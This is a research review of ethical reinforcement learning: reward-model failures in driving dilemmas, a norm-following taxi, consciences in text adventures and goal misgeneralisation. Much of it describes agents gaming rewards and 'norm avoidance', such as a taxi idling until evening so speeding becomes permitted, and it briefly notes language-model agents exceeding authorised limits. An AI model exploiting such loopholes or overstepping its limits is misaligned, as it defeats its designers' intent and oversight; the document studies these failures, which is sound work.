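The utilitarian agent chose the utilitarian answer in 17 of 40 test situations (42.5%). Training without the human feedback, on a reward written for the purpose, peaked at 90.3%, though that figure comes from the training curve, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that their raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to actively redirecting harm, and that the agent faithfully learned this preference.

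The agent's choices suggest a simpler failure. It sometimes swerved right but never left, although left was correct in half of the 200 situations. Raters who disliked redirecting harm would have objected to swerving either way. Always swerving left would have scored 50% over the full set, more than the trained agent scored in the test. The paper also reports that the learned score stopped improving while the agent's true performance kept getting worse. This happens when an agent exploits errors in a reward model, and with only two raters the model would have had many.

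"Self-sacrifice" is also hard to interpret. If the codebook counts only pedestrians, a car that endangers its own passengers to spare pedestrians is still giving the utilitarian answer.

Mbrice and colleagues write that the result describes these two raters and may not hold for anyone else. They also kept no statistics on agreement between the people who applied the codebook. Still, the ethics-shaping and language-model experiments used simulated people to represent human judgement, so even two real raters are an improvement. A larger study could have raters label all 200 situations directly, which would show whether they disagree with utilitarianism or the reward model predicted their judgements incorrectly.

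### Everyday risk or forced dilemmas

The two projects differ on when driving raises ethical questions. Mbrice and colleagues treat every junction where a collision is imminent as a kind of trolley problem. Li and Okhrin think that attention to such rare cases obscures the decisions a car makes all the time, such as how closely to follow and when to give way, and that these decisions together determine how safe a city's streets are.

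There is a good argument for planning for dilemmas. A car with no policy for an unavoidable collision will still do something, and its designers, unlike a startled driver, can think about the choice beforehand. But it isn't clear whose answer they should use. Li and Okhrin cite the Moral Machine experiment, a large survey in which preferences about such cases varied widely between cultures. Mbrice and colleagues cite a study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in which people favoured utilitarian choices in the abstract but resisted them when they or their families might be the victims.

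Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, argue that a car cannot make moral decisions. A computer manipulates symbols that mean nothing to it, they say, and labelling an image "cat" doesn't teach it what a cat is. They also argue that numbers can't capture the history and context on which values such as dignity depend. But they still hold designers responsible for the ethics of what they build. They imagine a coffee machine that chooses whom to serve, and serves young men but never old women. Its builders have to prevent this discrimination, even though the machine has no opinion about women.

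Evans and colleagues distinguish normal driving from situations where people's claims to safety conflict. In normal driving, they say, a car can satisfy everyone's claim at once, for example by slowing down and keeping its distance from cyclists. Sound engineering standards and accountable companies are enough for this. The car needs rules about whose claim comes first only in the second case, such as an unavoidable collision or a risky manoeuvre that pits the passengers' safety against someone else's. Their Ethical Valence Theory provides a way to weigh such claims, and designers make the ethical choice when they select among several decision rules that reflect different moral positions.

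Their division works if a claim to safety means a claim not to be hit. A car that waits behind the cyclist satisfies everybody and loses only time. The division works less well if people have a claim to low risk, because those claims conflict even on ordinary trips. When the car overtakes, every extra half-metre of room for the cyclist brings it closer to the oncoming traffic. Somebody has to decide how to divide that risk, and Li and Okhrin's cost makes the decision visible, although their weights don't have quite the effect they appear to have.

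Emergencies also don't have to be moral dilemmas. Waymo (2022) compares its cars' responses in urgent situations with those of a modeled human driver who never looks away from the hazard. The test measures how well the car avoids the crash or reduces serious injuries, so it doesn't require ranking victims.

For an agent that learns, everyday risk looks like a better target than emergencies, because its earlier choices affect how many emergencies it meets. An agent trained only on the last second before a crash can't learn to avoid the situation that led to it. In Li and Okhrin's scene, three agents had kept up their speed when a vehicle turned into the road. Two of them crashed and the third narrowly missed it. EthicAR gave way, so it never had to choose what to hit.

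## A taxi agent that follows norms, and agents that get around them

Li and Okhrin wrote a single risk formula on behalf of everyone on the road. Traffic rules are harder to handle this way because they have exceptions and people disagree about them. For example, a taxi company may want its cars to speed when a customer is late, while the police may forbid it in a city. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a system called π-NoCCHIO, in which software advisers representing such parties argue about whether a norm applies, and a simulated taxi learns from the outcome.

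### Advisers that argue about a speed limit

Each party's adviser is a list of arguments and the facts that make each argument relevant. One argument can attack another, which means that anyone who accepts the first has to reject the second. The norm also counts as an argument, so an exception is an argument that attacks the norm.

One norm, for example, forbids speeding. The taxi company's adviser attacks it with the argument "the customer is late", and the police adviser attacks that argument with "no exceptions in cities". To settle the dispute, the program accepts every relevant argument that no other relevant argument attacks. It rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeats both steps with the arguments that are left.

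If the customer is on time, no argument attacks the norm, so speeding is forbidden. If the customer is late and the taxi is on a country road, the company's argument cancels the norm. If the customer is late and the taxi is in a city, the police's argument defeats the company's, so the norm applies. When two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the parties determines which one prevails. If the ranking doesn't settle the conflict, the norm doesn't apply.

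A component called the judge then returns −1 for each norm that applied and that the taxi disobeyed, and 0 for every other norm. In one of Alcaraz's examples, the taxi has stopped on a city street beside a nearly empty car park. It gets 0 for the speed limit, since it isn't moving. The norm against stopping on the road has an exception for taxis, but the police adviser's argument that there is parking nearby cancels the exception, so the taxi gets −1 for that norm.

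This judge assesses a move's result, whereas Pac-Man's normative supervisor ruled out moves in advance. The taxi therefore needs the advisers only during training. Alcaraz proposes removing them from the finished taxi, so that nobody can read the company's private reasoning in it, and reconnecting them after an accident to find out which norms applied. Alcaraz also offers an algorithm, ARIA, that derives the arguments from records of past decisions, but a designer must first supply the norms.

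### Fewest violations first

Like Neufeld's norm-guided Pac-Man, the taxi learns separate Q-values for the task reward and for violations. It uses lexicographic selection, which keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations and then takes the one with the highest expected task reward. Suppose a customer is waiting on a city street with a limit of 50 km/h and a parking place nearby. Stopping at once is worth 100 and driving on at 70 km/h is worth 80, but each involves one violation. Driving to the parking place involves no violations and is worth 60 at 50 km/h and 40 at 30 km/h, so the taxi drives there at 50 km/h.

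Alcaraz also tested a tolerant version, δ-lexicographic selection, which keeps every action whose expected violations are within δ of the lowest.

| Action | Expected violations | Expected task reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 |
| C | 0.2 | 15 |

Under strict selection, the agent picks A. With δ = 0.3, both A and C pass the first test, and the agent picks C because its reward is higher. With δ = 1, all three pass and the agent picks B.

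A small margin would let the delivery car leave its garage even though every trip carries a one-in-a-million risk. It would also stop the agent from rejecting a good action over a difference of 0.001 in expected violations, which may just be an error in its estimates.

The disadvantage is that the margin applies to each decision separately. An agent that accepts 0.2 extra expected violations at each of ten decisions can commit two extra violations on average, even though δ is only 0.3. Singh and colleagues' budget for each episode avoids this because their agent keeps a running count.

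### Four versions of a taxi job

Alcaraz tested both kinds of selection on a 10 by 10 grid of road, pavement and walls. The taxi gets a reward of 100 for collecting one of two passengers and driving to a building. One passenger waits on the road and the other at a parking place, and collecting the one at the parking place reduces the reward by 5. Each slow move reduces it by 1 and each fast move by 0.5, but a fast move counts as speeding.

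Three norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. The taxi may speed in the evening with a passenger on board, because the passenger then counts as late. It may stop on the road because it is a taxi, unless it is off duty or there is parking nearby. An episode lasts at most 60 steps and runs from morning to night.

The taxis trained for two million steps. Alcaraz then observed the behaviour of each in a separate run.

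| Task | What changes | Best reward without violations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | Nothing | 79 | 77, avoiding violations |
| Taxi-B | Moves are free until pick-up, and a pick-up earns 50, or 45 at the parking place | 140.5 | 140.5, no violations |
| Taxi-C | As Taxi-B, but the ban on speeding sometimes applies despite the exception | Not reported | Obeyed the reinstated ban |
| Taxi-D | A short cut crosses the pavement | Not reported | Strict taxi kept to the road, tolerant taxi took the short cut with one violation |

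The taxi fell two points short in Taxi-A because its state records time only in blocks of five steps. It couldn't detect when the morning was about to end, so it took a step back instead of collecting its passenger. Taxi-C simulates a human operator who has a 10% chance of switching a norm back on. In Taxi-D, the tolerant taxi (δ = 1) earned more than the strict one, but Alcaraz doesn't say how much more. He doesn't give separate rewards for the two versions in the other tasks.

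These results show that the system works, but not that the arguing helps. In these tasks, the same facts always lead to the same verdict, so a short list of rules with exceptions would have produced the same violation signal. Alcaraz compares only his own two versions, and it would have been useful to also compare them with a taxi trained on such a list. Separate advisers would show an advantage when a party changes its mind or when many parties disagree, but none of the four tasks includes either situation.

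The taxi agent also depends on a table of Q-values, and Alcaraz leaves versions with deep neural networks to future work. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) find in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* that most methods for teaching norms suit fairly small state spaces. They combine the restraining bolts from Neufeld's earlier work with deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate Q-values.

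### Waiting until speeding is allowed

The taxi in Taxi-B earned the highest possible reward without violating any norms, but it did so by waiting until the evening, when it could drive fast, instead of going straight to its passenger.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the passenger at the parking place is 5 moves away, the building is 9 moves further on, evening begins after 15 moves, and rewards are not discounted.

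| Plan | Fast moves | Violations | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the passenger at once, drive slowly | 0 | 0 | 45 + 100 − 9 = 136 |
| Collect the passenger at once, drive fast | 9 | 9 | 45 + 100 − 4.5 = 140.5 |
| Wait for evening, then collect and drive fast | 9 | 0 | 45 + 100 − 4.5 = 140.5 |

The first plan delivers the passenger before evening, so nobody is late. In the third plan, the passenger is late only because the taxi waited. Neither plan violates a norm, so under lexicographic selection the agent picks the one with the higher reward, which is to wait. Putting norms strictly first doesn't prevent this, and neither does a guarantee that the agent will minimise violations, such as the one the AI research website AIhub describes for ordered restraining bolts.

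*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "norm avoidance" for when an agent follows the formal rules but uses a loophole to get around their purpose. People do this too. Alcaraz mentions the rise in dog adoptions during the COVID-19 lockdowns, which observers attributed partly to people wanting a permitted reason to go outside.

Norm avoidance is different from violating a norm. An agent fails to comply with a norm when it does what the norm forbids, but this is a violation only if the norm applies at the time. The waiting taxi fails to comply with the speed limit nine times without violating it, because it first brings about the exception.

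Norm avoidance also differs from reward hacking, in which an agent optimises a reward that only approximates what its designers want, and so does badly by their real standard. The cyclist that rode in circles to collect shaping rewards is an example. According to Alcaraz, a reward-hacking agent fails at its task, while a norm-avoiding agent completes it in a way nobody intended. The taxi, for example, does deliver its passenger. But the violation count also only approximates what the designers want, so norm avoidance could equally be described as reward hacking applied to that count. The distinction is still useful in practice, because correcting the task reward wouldn't remove the loophole in the norm.

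Alcaraz doubts that writing better norms would be enough, since programmers have overlooked conceptual flaws many times. In Taxi-B, the designer could allow speeding only if the taxi is late "through no fault of its own", but the program would then need a definition of fault.

### Holding the agent responsible for the exception

Alcaraz's remedies include such a definition. The agent learns extra Q-values that estimate whether a norm will be cancelled and whether the agent will fail to comply with it. The agent is responsible for cancelling a norm if another available action would have given the norm a better chance of staying in force. For the rest of the episode, the agent remembers that it was responsible.

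The simplest remedy, Lex, minimises violations first. It then minimises non-compliance with norms that the agent is responsible for cancelling, and only then maximises the task reward. In the simplified taxi example, collecting the passenger immediately would have kept the speed limit in force, so a taxi that waits is responsible for cancelling it. Lex therefore counts the taxi's speeding as non-compliance, and driving slowly becomes the better plan.

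Lex doesn't help if something other than the agent cancels the norm. Suppose a car may drive on the pavement only when the road is blocked, and an obstacle blocks the road. The car didn't put the obstacle there, so Lex lets it use the pavement even if there is a slightly longer way round. Lex-C adds two steps before the agent considers the task reward. The agent first tries to reach as many of its goals as possible, then prefers the route that complies best with all the norms, including cancelled ones.

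The third remedy, Lex-O, also excuses an agent that cancelled a norm while pursuing another goal. It does so only if the designer had listed that goal and the agent could have expected to reach it without violations and without disobeying the norm it was cancelling.

Alcaraz tested the remedies on six small decision problems, which differ in who cancels the norm, whether a fully compliant path to the goal exists, and whether the path to a second goal also cancels the norm.

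| Case | Agent cancels norm | Compliant path | Second goal | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blocked road, no way round | No | No | No | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Blocked road, longer way round | No | Yes | No | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Use too little shared power, then buy more | Yes | No | No | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4. Give power to neighbours, then buy more | Yes | No | Yes | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
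| 5. Tram leaves late, then speeds | Yes | Yes | No | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 6. Tram waits at a busy stop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

In cases 3 and 4, a household's energy agent may buy from the national grid only if it has less power than it needs. In case 3, it deliberately takes too little from a shared pool so that it can buy cheap power and store it. It should take the proper amount and give up the purchase, and all three remedies make it do so. In case 4, the agent runs short because it has shared power with its neighbours, which is a goal in its own right. Alcaraz thinks it should then be free to buy, but only Lex-O allows this.

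In both tram cases, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. In case 5, the tram waits to pick up extra passengers and then speeds, though it should have left on time. In case 6, waiting at a very busy stop is a goal of its own, so the delay is acceptable, but the tram should still obey the speed limit and make up the time with a shorter stop later.

Lex-O passes all six cases, but these cases are weak evidence that it would work elsewhere. Each problem has only a few states and no chance events, and Alcaraz judged the answers by the same definition he used to design the remedies. He scored ties strictly, by recording the worst of the equally good paths. But the comparison doesn't include an agent that minimises violations and then maximises reward, the kind that found the loophole in Taxi-B. He also didn't test the remedies in Taxi-B.

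Case 4 is also debatable. Alcaraz notes that readers who think the agent shouldn't buy power after sharing can use Lex-C, which passes every case by their standard. Choosing between Lex-C and Lex-O is therefore partly a moral decision.

### When there was a good reason for the exception

A police officer who meets someone walking a dog during a lockdown can't tell whether they have owned it for years or adopted it last week to get out of the house. Similarly, someone who looks only at the energy agent's meter can see that it takes less than it needs from the pool and then buys more, but can't tell whether it does so to get around a norm.

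Lex-O uses the designer's list of goals to tell the two cases apart. If "share power with neighbours" is on the list, the agent may buy afterwards. If the designer forgot to list it, generosity counts against the agent just as a trick would. Similarly, unless making way for ambulances is a listed goal, a taxi that stops to let one pass would be responsible for being late, because it could have stayed on schedule by driving on.

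Alcaraz thinks the problem is easier for machines than for people, because an artificial agent can't be insincere about its intentions and has no right to adopt a dog. But people supply the list of goals, and they may have hidden motives even though a table of Q-values does not. A taxi company that wanted its cars to speed could list "wait for the evening rush" as a goal. Its taxis would then have an excuse for being late, although Lex-O would still prefer a legal speed if it reached the same goals.

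A designer could test a suspected detour by removing the benefit of the exception and retraining the agent. If the taxi no longer waits for evening when fast and slow moves carry the same penalty, it was waiting for the chance to speed. If the tram still waits at the busy stop when speeding has no benefit, the passengers there were reason enough to wait. This is the same kind of check as moving the cat to see whether the car was responding to the cat or to the square. It doesn't require a list of good reasons, but somebody has to suspect the detour first.

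Several agents could also get around a norm together. If two taxis each cause the delay that allows the other to speed, then under Alcaraz's definition neither is responsible for its own exception. He leaves this problem open and suggests that future research also study agents' intentions with symbolic methods.

### Learning which reasons outweigh others

Alcaraz's advisers need their arguments before training begins, but the agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* learns its reasons from corrections. It is a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge, where it may bump into people and push them into the water. Anyone who falls in will drown unless the robot helps.

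At first, the robot has no moral reasons and drives past a drowning person. After a moral judge tells it that it had a reason to rescue the person, the robot adds a rule to rescue anyone in the water, which other reasons can override. The same kind of feedback can teach it that a person on the bridge is a reason not to push. If somebody on the bridge blocks the way to a drowning person, the robot can't follow both rules, and further feedback teaches it which one has priority. If rescue has priority, the robot may push one person into the water to reach another, which the thesis describes as arguably justifiable.

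Separate modules then carry out the duties. A shield can block moves that would push somebody, while a trained network can steer the robot towards a person in the water. The prototype learned its rules from feedback and acted on them, but the feedback came from a program with fixed rules, so the experiment again used a simulated judge instead of people. The thesis also raises the objection that this kind of reasoning neglects consequences and their probabilities. For example, a rule that puts rescue first applies whether the rescue is nearly certain to succeed or almost hopeless.

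Case-by-case feedback could help against norm avoidance, because a judge who sees a taxi idling until evening can object even if nobody foresaw the trick. But the taxi can turn the objection into a rule only if the facts available to it include something like "the passenger is late because I waited". If they include only that the passenger is late, the correction will also apply to taxis delayed by traffic.

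The robot on the bridge has less incentive to exploit loopholes than the taxi does. In Taxi-B, the exception permits the taxi to do something that earns more reward. A person in the water obliges the robot to interrupt its delivery, so it gains nothing by causing the emergency. But if a designer rewarded the robot for each rescue, it could earn more by pushing people in.

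## Whether trained restraint carries over to new situations

In most of these experiments, researchers tested their agents in the same small worlds where they had trained them. Wu and Lin's robot, for example, met the same babies on the same squares in every episode. A robot in a real building would soon meet something its training had left out, and its restraint might or might not carry over.

An agent can cope with one kind of change and fail at another, so saying that its good behaviour "generalises" means little without naming the kind of change. The layout may be new, as when the cat lies on a different square or the babies are in a different room. The protected entity may be new, as when a child is on the road instead of a cat. Or the task may be new, as when a car that learned to deliver parcels starts carrying passengers.

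### What the state description settles in advance

If two situations give an agent the same inputs, it will behave the same way in both, whatever it has learned. A reader can therefore use the list of inputs to rule out some kinds of transfer without running an experiment.

The robot in the room of babies receives only its own coordinates, so training teaches it only a safe route through that one room. Suppose it has learned an 18-move route to the milk that avoids every quiet baby, and somebody then moves all the babies to random squares. The robot can't detect the change, so it follows its old route and, on average, steps on as many quiet babies as a robot that never received an ethical reward.

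Wu and Lin's car can handle cats anywhere on the road because its state includes the distance to the nearest cat, but it has no input for a child. If the software that measures the distances ignores children, the car's state is the same whether the road has a child on it or is empty, and the car drives straight on. If the software reports the child as a cat, the car tries to avoid the child but accepts only as much risk of a crash as it would for a cat. In both cases, the people who wrote the software determined how the car treats children, and more training with cats won't change that.

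Describing situations too coarsely can also make an agent show restraint where it isn't needed. Neufeld's norm-guided Pac-Man, whose features at first didn't record a ghost's colour, would have avoided a new green ghost too. This helps when the new entity deserves protection, but a car that treated every object as a cat would swerve unnecessarily to avoid plastic bags.

Retraining an agent for a new task can erase its restraint, because in ethics shaping the task reward and the ethical reward update the same Q-values. With a penalty of 8, for example, the car learned to accept a one-in-four risk of a collision rather than hit a cat. Its estimate for driving over the cat settled at −7.5, below the −5 for moving right. If the designers retrain the car for a new job without the penalty, expecting it to keep avoiding cats, each hit now earns 0.5. Random exploration will lead the car to hit some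 cats, and after four hits the estimate rises above −5 and the car goes back to driving over them.

Neufeld's Pac-Man and Alcaraz's taxi keep violations in separate Q-values, but this only partly helps restraint carry over to new tasks. Those values estimate future violations, which depend on the agent's task because the task affects where it goes next. Turning into a street with a low speed limit may be harmless for a taxi that stops at the first house but risky for one that has to cross the whole district before a deadline. The norm is the same for both taxis, but the second has to relearn which moves lead to a violation.

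We can tell from an agent's inputs only what can't transfer, so we have to test what does, and few of the agents so far were tested for this. Li and Okhrin tested EthicAR on unseen recorded traffic, where the layout varied but the kinds of road user and the task stayed the same. Dubey and colleagues call AMULED task-agnostic, but they trained a separate agent for each task.

### One conscience for 25 stories

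A designer can also keep the moral judgement in a separate program that reads ordinary language. This program doesn't need a new input for a child, because "child" is just another word. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues tested this idea in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) on 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. The player reads a description of a scene and types a command, such as "take the lamp".

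Student annotators spent six months reading the games' source code, more than 400,000 lines, and marking morally relevant events. They rated each event's severity from 1 to 3, with trespassing at 1, theft at 2 and murder at 3. The games' own scores are a poor guide to moral behavior, since 17.2% of the actions that earned points in walkthroughs by human experts were immoral.

The agent, CALM, uses a language model to propose commands and learns a Q-value for each. A second language model acts as its "artificial conscience". That model had learned to recognise wrongdoing from short everyday scenarios and had not trained on the games. The program turns each proposed command into a sentence, such as "I take the lamp.", and the conscience scores how immoral it is. If the score is above a threshold, the program lowers the Q-value:

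Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − k

Here c is the text the agent has read, a is the command, and k is the strength of the penalty, which Hendrycks and colleagues set at 10. They chose the threshold so that the conscience would wrongly flag about 10% of harmless commands.

Suppose CALM is choosing between "hit the guard", with a Q-value of 6, and "show the pass", with a Q-value of 4. It chooses commands with probabilities proportional to e^Q, so it hits the guard 88% of the time. If the conscience flags that command, its Q-value drops to −4 and its probability to about 0.03%. The agent can learn this without hitting anybody. With the conscience, the agent did less harm at every stage of training.

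| Agent | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among CALM's commands | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| CALM, conscience used as a penalty in the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| CALM, conscience lowers Q-values | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| CALM, annotators' labels used as a penalty in the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| CALM, annotators' labels lower Q-values | 0.13 | 3.52% |
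| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

Immorality is the total severity of the harm the agent does to others. The conscience, a classifier trained on everyday life, reduced it by 39% with almost no loss of progress, and lowered it in 22 of the 25 games. (The paper's text gives 64% and 23 games, which don't match its tables.) The games' stories include a kidnapping at a circus, a locked-door murder and a novice magician's quest, so the classifier was useful in some settings very different from everyday life.

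However, only the classifier carried over from one game to the next. The agent trained from scratch in each game, with the conscience in place throughout. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent trained with the conscience would behave well in a new game without it.

The benefit was also uneven, with two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, accounting for about half of the total reduction in harm. In three games, the agent did more harm with the conscience than without it. Hendrycks and colleagues started the agents at five different places in each story so they would see more of it, but the agents still earned less than 4% of the available points, so they missed most of what happens in these games.

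The conscience's mistakes account for the difference between 1.90 and 0.13. It reads the command but not the scene, so "I take the lamp" gets the same score whether the lamp is abandoned or belongs to somebody. As with the delivery car, the input lacks the information that makes the act wrong. The model was also weak by current standards, with 63.4% accuracy on a hard set of moral questions. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but it would also need the scene as input.

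A later test on five of the games was less encouraging. In *Patronus*, Sagar compared agents by the number of vices they committed for each percent of the game they completed. The agent with the 2021 conscience scored 0.10, slightly worse than plain CALM's 0.09, and it made less progress (5.00% versus 6.55%). The two studies don't measure quite the same thing, because Sagar trained the agents for fewer steps and counted vices using labels from a language model. He fully agreed with only 71% of the 150 labels he checked. The choice of games also seems to matter, because in the original tables the conscience reduced immorality in these five games by only about 16%.

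Sagar's own method labels each event separately for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the five dimensions of Moral Foundations Theory, so a designer can weight them differently. His agent scored 0.03 and completed 6.29%. However, the same labels both steered and scored the agent, and each new game needs its own set, so the method loses a classifier's ability to judge an unfamiliar story. The agent also seemed to do more good deeds, but nearly all of them came from one game, *Enchanter*, where each warning of danger counted as an act of care by the player.

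### Classifiers in unfamiliar games

MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023, is a larger collection of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player chooses from a list of options instead of typing commands. The labels cover ethical violations such as deception, theft and killing, as well as power-seeking and harm to other characters' well-being.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, compared several agents on ten of the games. One was Pan and colleagues' agent, which has an artificial conscience that lowers the Q-values of harmful options during training. Mujtaba and colleagues' own method leaves a finished agent as it is and steers it during play. They trained a classifier for each type of violation on other games in the collection, and the classifiers were right 88.8% of the time on average. The steered agent chooses an option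 with probability

(1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

where the classifier gives a high probability to options that look harmless, and α sets its influence.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 162 |
| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 | 102 |
| Classifier during play, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 |
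| Classifier during play, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 |

Violation scores are relative to an agent that picks options at random, whose score is set to 100. The agent trained only for points had a much higher violation score than the random agent. Adding the conscience removed about nine tenths of that excess, and the agent still earned 93% of the points.

The steered agents lost more points for a similar result, nearly half of them with α = 0.5. This follows from the formula. If the agent would kill a guard with probability 0.9 and the classifier gives that option 0.05, the mixture still gives it 0.475, and even a perfect classifier could not lower it below 0.45. Raising α to 1 removes this limit, but then the classifier makes every choice and the agent uses nothing it learned about the game. With that setting, the agent scored no better than the random agent.

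Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method aligns agents better than the earlier ones. At α = 1 it halved the killing, and a designer can choose a new target without retraining the agent. But each steered agent avoids only one type of violation, and the older method reduced overall violations nearly as much while losing only a small fraction as many points. The classifiers' ability to recognise harm carried over well to new games. Most of the loss came from the way the formula combined the classifiers' outputs with the agent's.

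### From one matrix game to four others

In the text games, the judge checks every move the agent makes. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, instead trained the agent itself to show restraint. Their agent is a language model that plays matrix games, in which two players each choose one of two actions and a table gives the payoffs. They trained it on the iterated prisoner's dilemma and tested it on four other matrix games.

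The training used two kinds of moral reward. One enforced a norm by penalizing the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. The other, a utilitarian reward, was the sum of both players' payoffs.

The norm carried over to the other games, but the utilitarian model cooperated whatever the payoffs were. In a game that pays each player 1 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, a utilitarian should want both to defect, for a total of 8, but this model would still cooperate. Its behaviour also changed when Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two action labels, so it had partly learned to prefer a label, much as the robot had learned to prefer certain squares.

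The difference between the two rewards may come from what varied during training. The norm depends on the partner's last move, which changed from round to round and looks the same in every matrix game. The utilitarian reward depends on the payoffs, which stayed the same throughout training. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always raises the total, so the model could earn the same reward by always cooperating, without learning to work out the total.

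*MoralReason* objects that the test games are too similar to the training game to prove that anything generalised. This is a fair objection to the claim that the norm generalised. But the similarity makes the utilitarian failure more informative, because a model that ignores the payoffs in such a similar game is unlikely to weigh consequences well in an unfamiliar one.

### The coin at the end of the level

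Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent acts competently in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated it experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and enemies, and collects a coin. The only reward is 10 for collecting the coin.

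The game generates its levels automatically, so the agent had to learn to jump and dodge in many different layouts. But in training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

The reward function correctly rewarded collecting the coin, and the agent collected it in training. But running to the right earned exactly the same reward and was apparently easier to learn. Nothing in training distinguished the two goals, so the agent wasn't using a loophole, as agents do in norm avoidance. Moving the coin is the same test as moving the cat on the delivery car's road.

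Langosco and colleagues contrast pursuing a wrong goal with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. They argue that a wrong goal may be more dangerous because the agent uses all its skill to pursue it. They expect agents to learn wrong goals when training is varied enough to teach real skill but some simpler or more frequent signal always accompanies the reward.

Agents can also follow signals other than position. In one maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Its reward in training had not depended on whether it followed colour or shape, so the preference came from the network's own tendencies. In another maze, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for the chests. After training where keys were scarce, it tended to collect every key when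 they were plentiful before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

A car could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it learns from camera images and gets a penalty for hitting an injured animal. In every training scene, the injured animals are cats lying still, and everything else on the road is moving. The rules "avoid stationary objects" and "avoid injured animals" then produce the same behaviour, so we can't use the number of cats hit in training to determine which rule the car learned.

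| Object ahead | Car that avoids stationary objects | Car that avoids injured animals |
|---|---|---|
| Injured cat lying still (the only case in training) | Goes round it | Goes round it |
| Injured cat crawling | Hits it | Goes round it |
| Cardboard box | Swerves | Drives over it |

If the car had learned the wrong goal, it would risk a collision to avoid a cardboard box just as readily as to avoid a cat.

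This is an analogy, not an experimental result. Wu and Lin's car can't confuse cats with boxes in this way, because its state includes a separate input for the distance to cats. But it can't detect anything that lacks its own input. A camera removes that limit, but the learning process then determines which features of the image affect the car's behavior.

In 2025 and 2026, developers of much larger agents built on language models reported cases in which an agent exceeded what its operators had authorised. These cases are harder to explain than those in the small simulations because the agents choose among an enormous range of commands and software tools instead of three or four moves, and their limits are often written instructions instead of a term in a reward function. A researcher can change one feature for the car or the CoinRun agent and watch what happens, but with a large agent it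 may be unclear whether it misread its instructions, learned the wrong goal or put its task ahead of the limit. The small experiments help describe these possibilities, but they don't show which one occurred.

### Training scenes that separate the two goals

The remedy with the most direct evidence is to vary whatever the agent might be relying on by mistake. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at finding it elsewhere. It is surprising that so little variation helped, because an agent that ignored the coin would have missed it in at most 2% of levels, lowering its average reward by no more than 0.2 out of 10.

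*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin somewhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere.

A little variation isn't always enough. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When they gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. A designer therefore can't assume that the 2% from CoinRun will work for injured cats.

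Variety in training doesn't help if it is the wrong kind. *CoinRun* (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always on the right, and gave a second agent, ACE, further training on levels where the coin had moved, without any information about the reward there. The paper reports that ACE learned the correct goal. The equivalent for a car would be learning from ordinary streets where nobody has labelled the animals. That would save labour, but the streets would still have to include some crawling cats and cardboard boxes.

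In CoinRun, the researchers already knew they had to move the coin, and moving it was easy. The car's designers would have to guess which features the car might be using in place of injury, such as stillness, size, colour or position in the lane, and find scenes that separate each feature from injury. Testing on new scenes won't reveal a feature they missed if it still coincides with injury in those scenes. If every cyclist in a set of recordings rides near the kerb, a car that has only learned to leave room at the kerb will pass a test on unseen recordings from the same set, then drive too close to a cyclist who is turning left.
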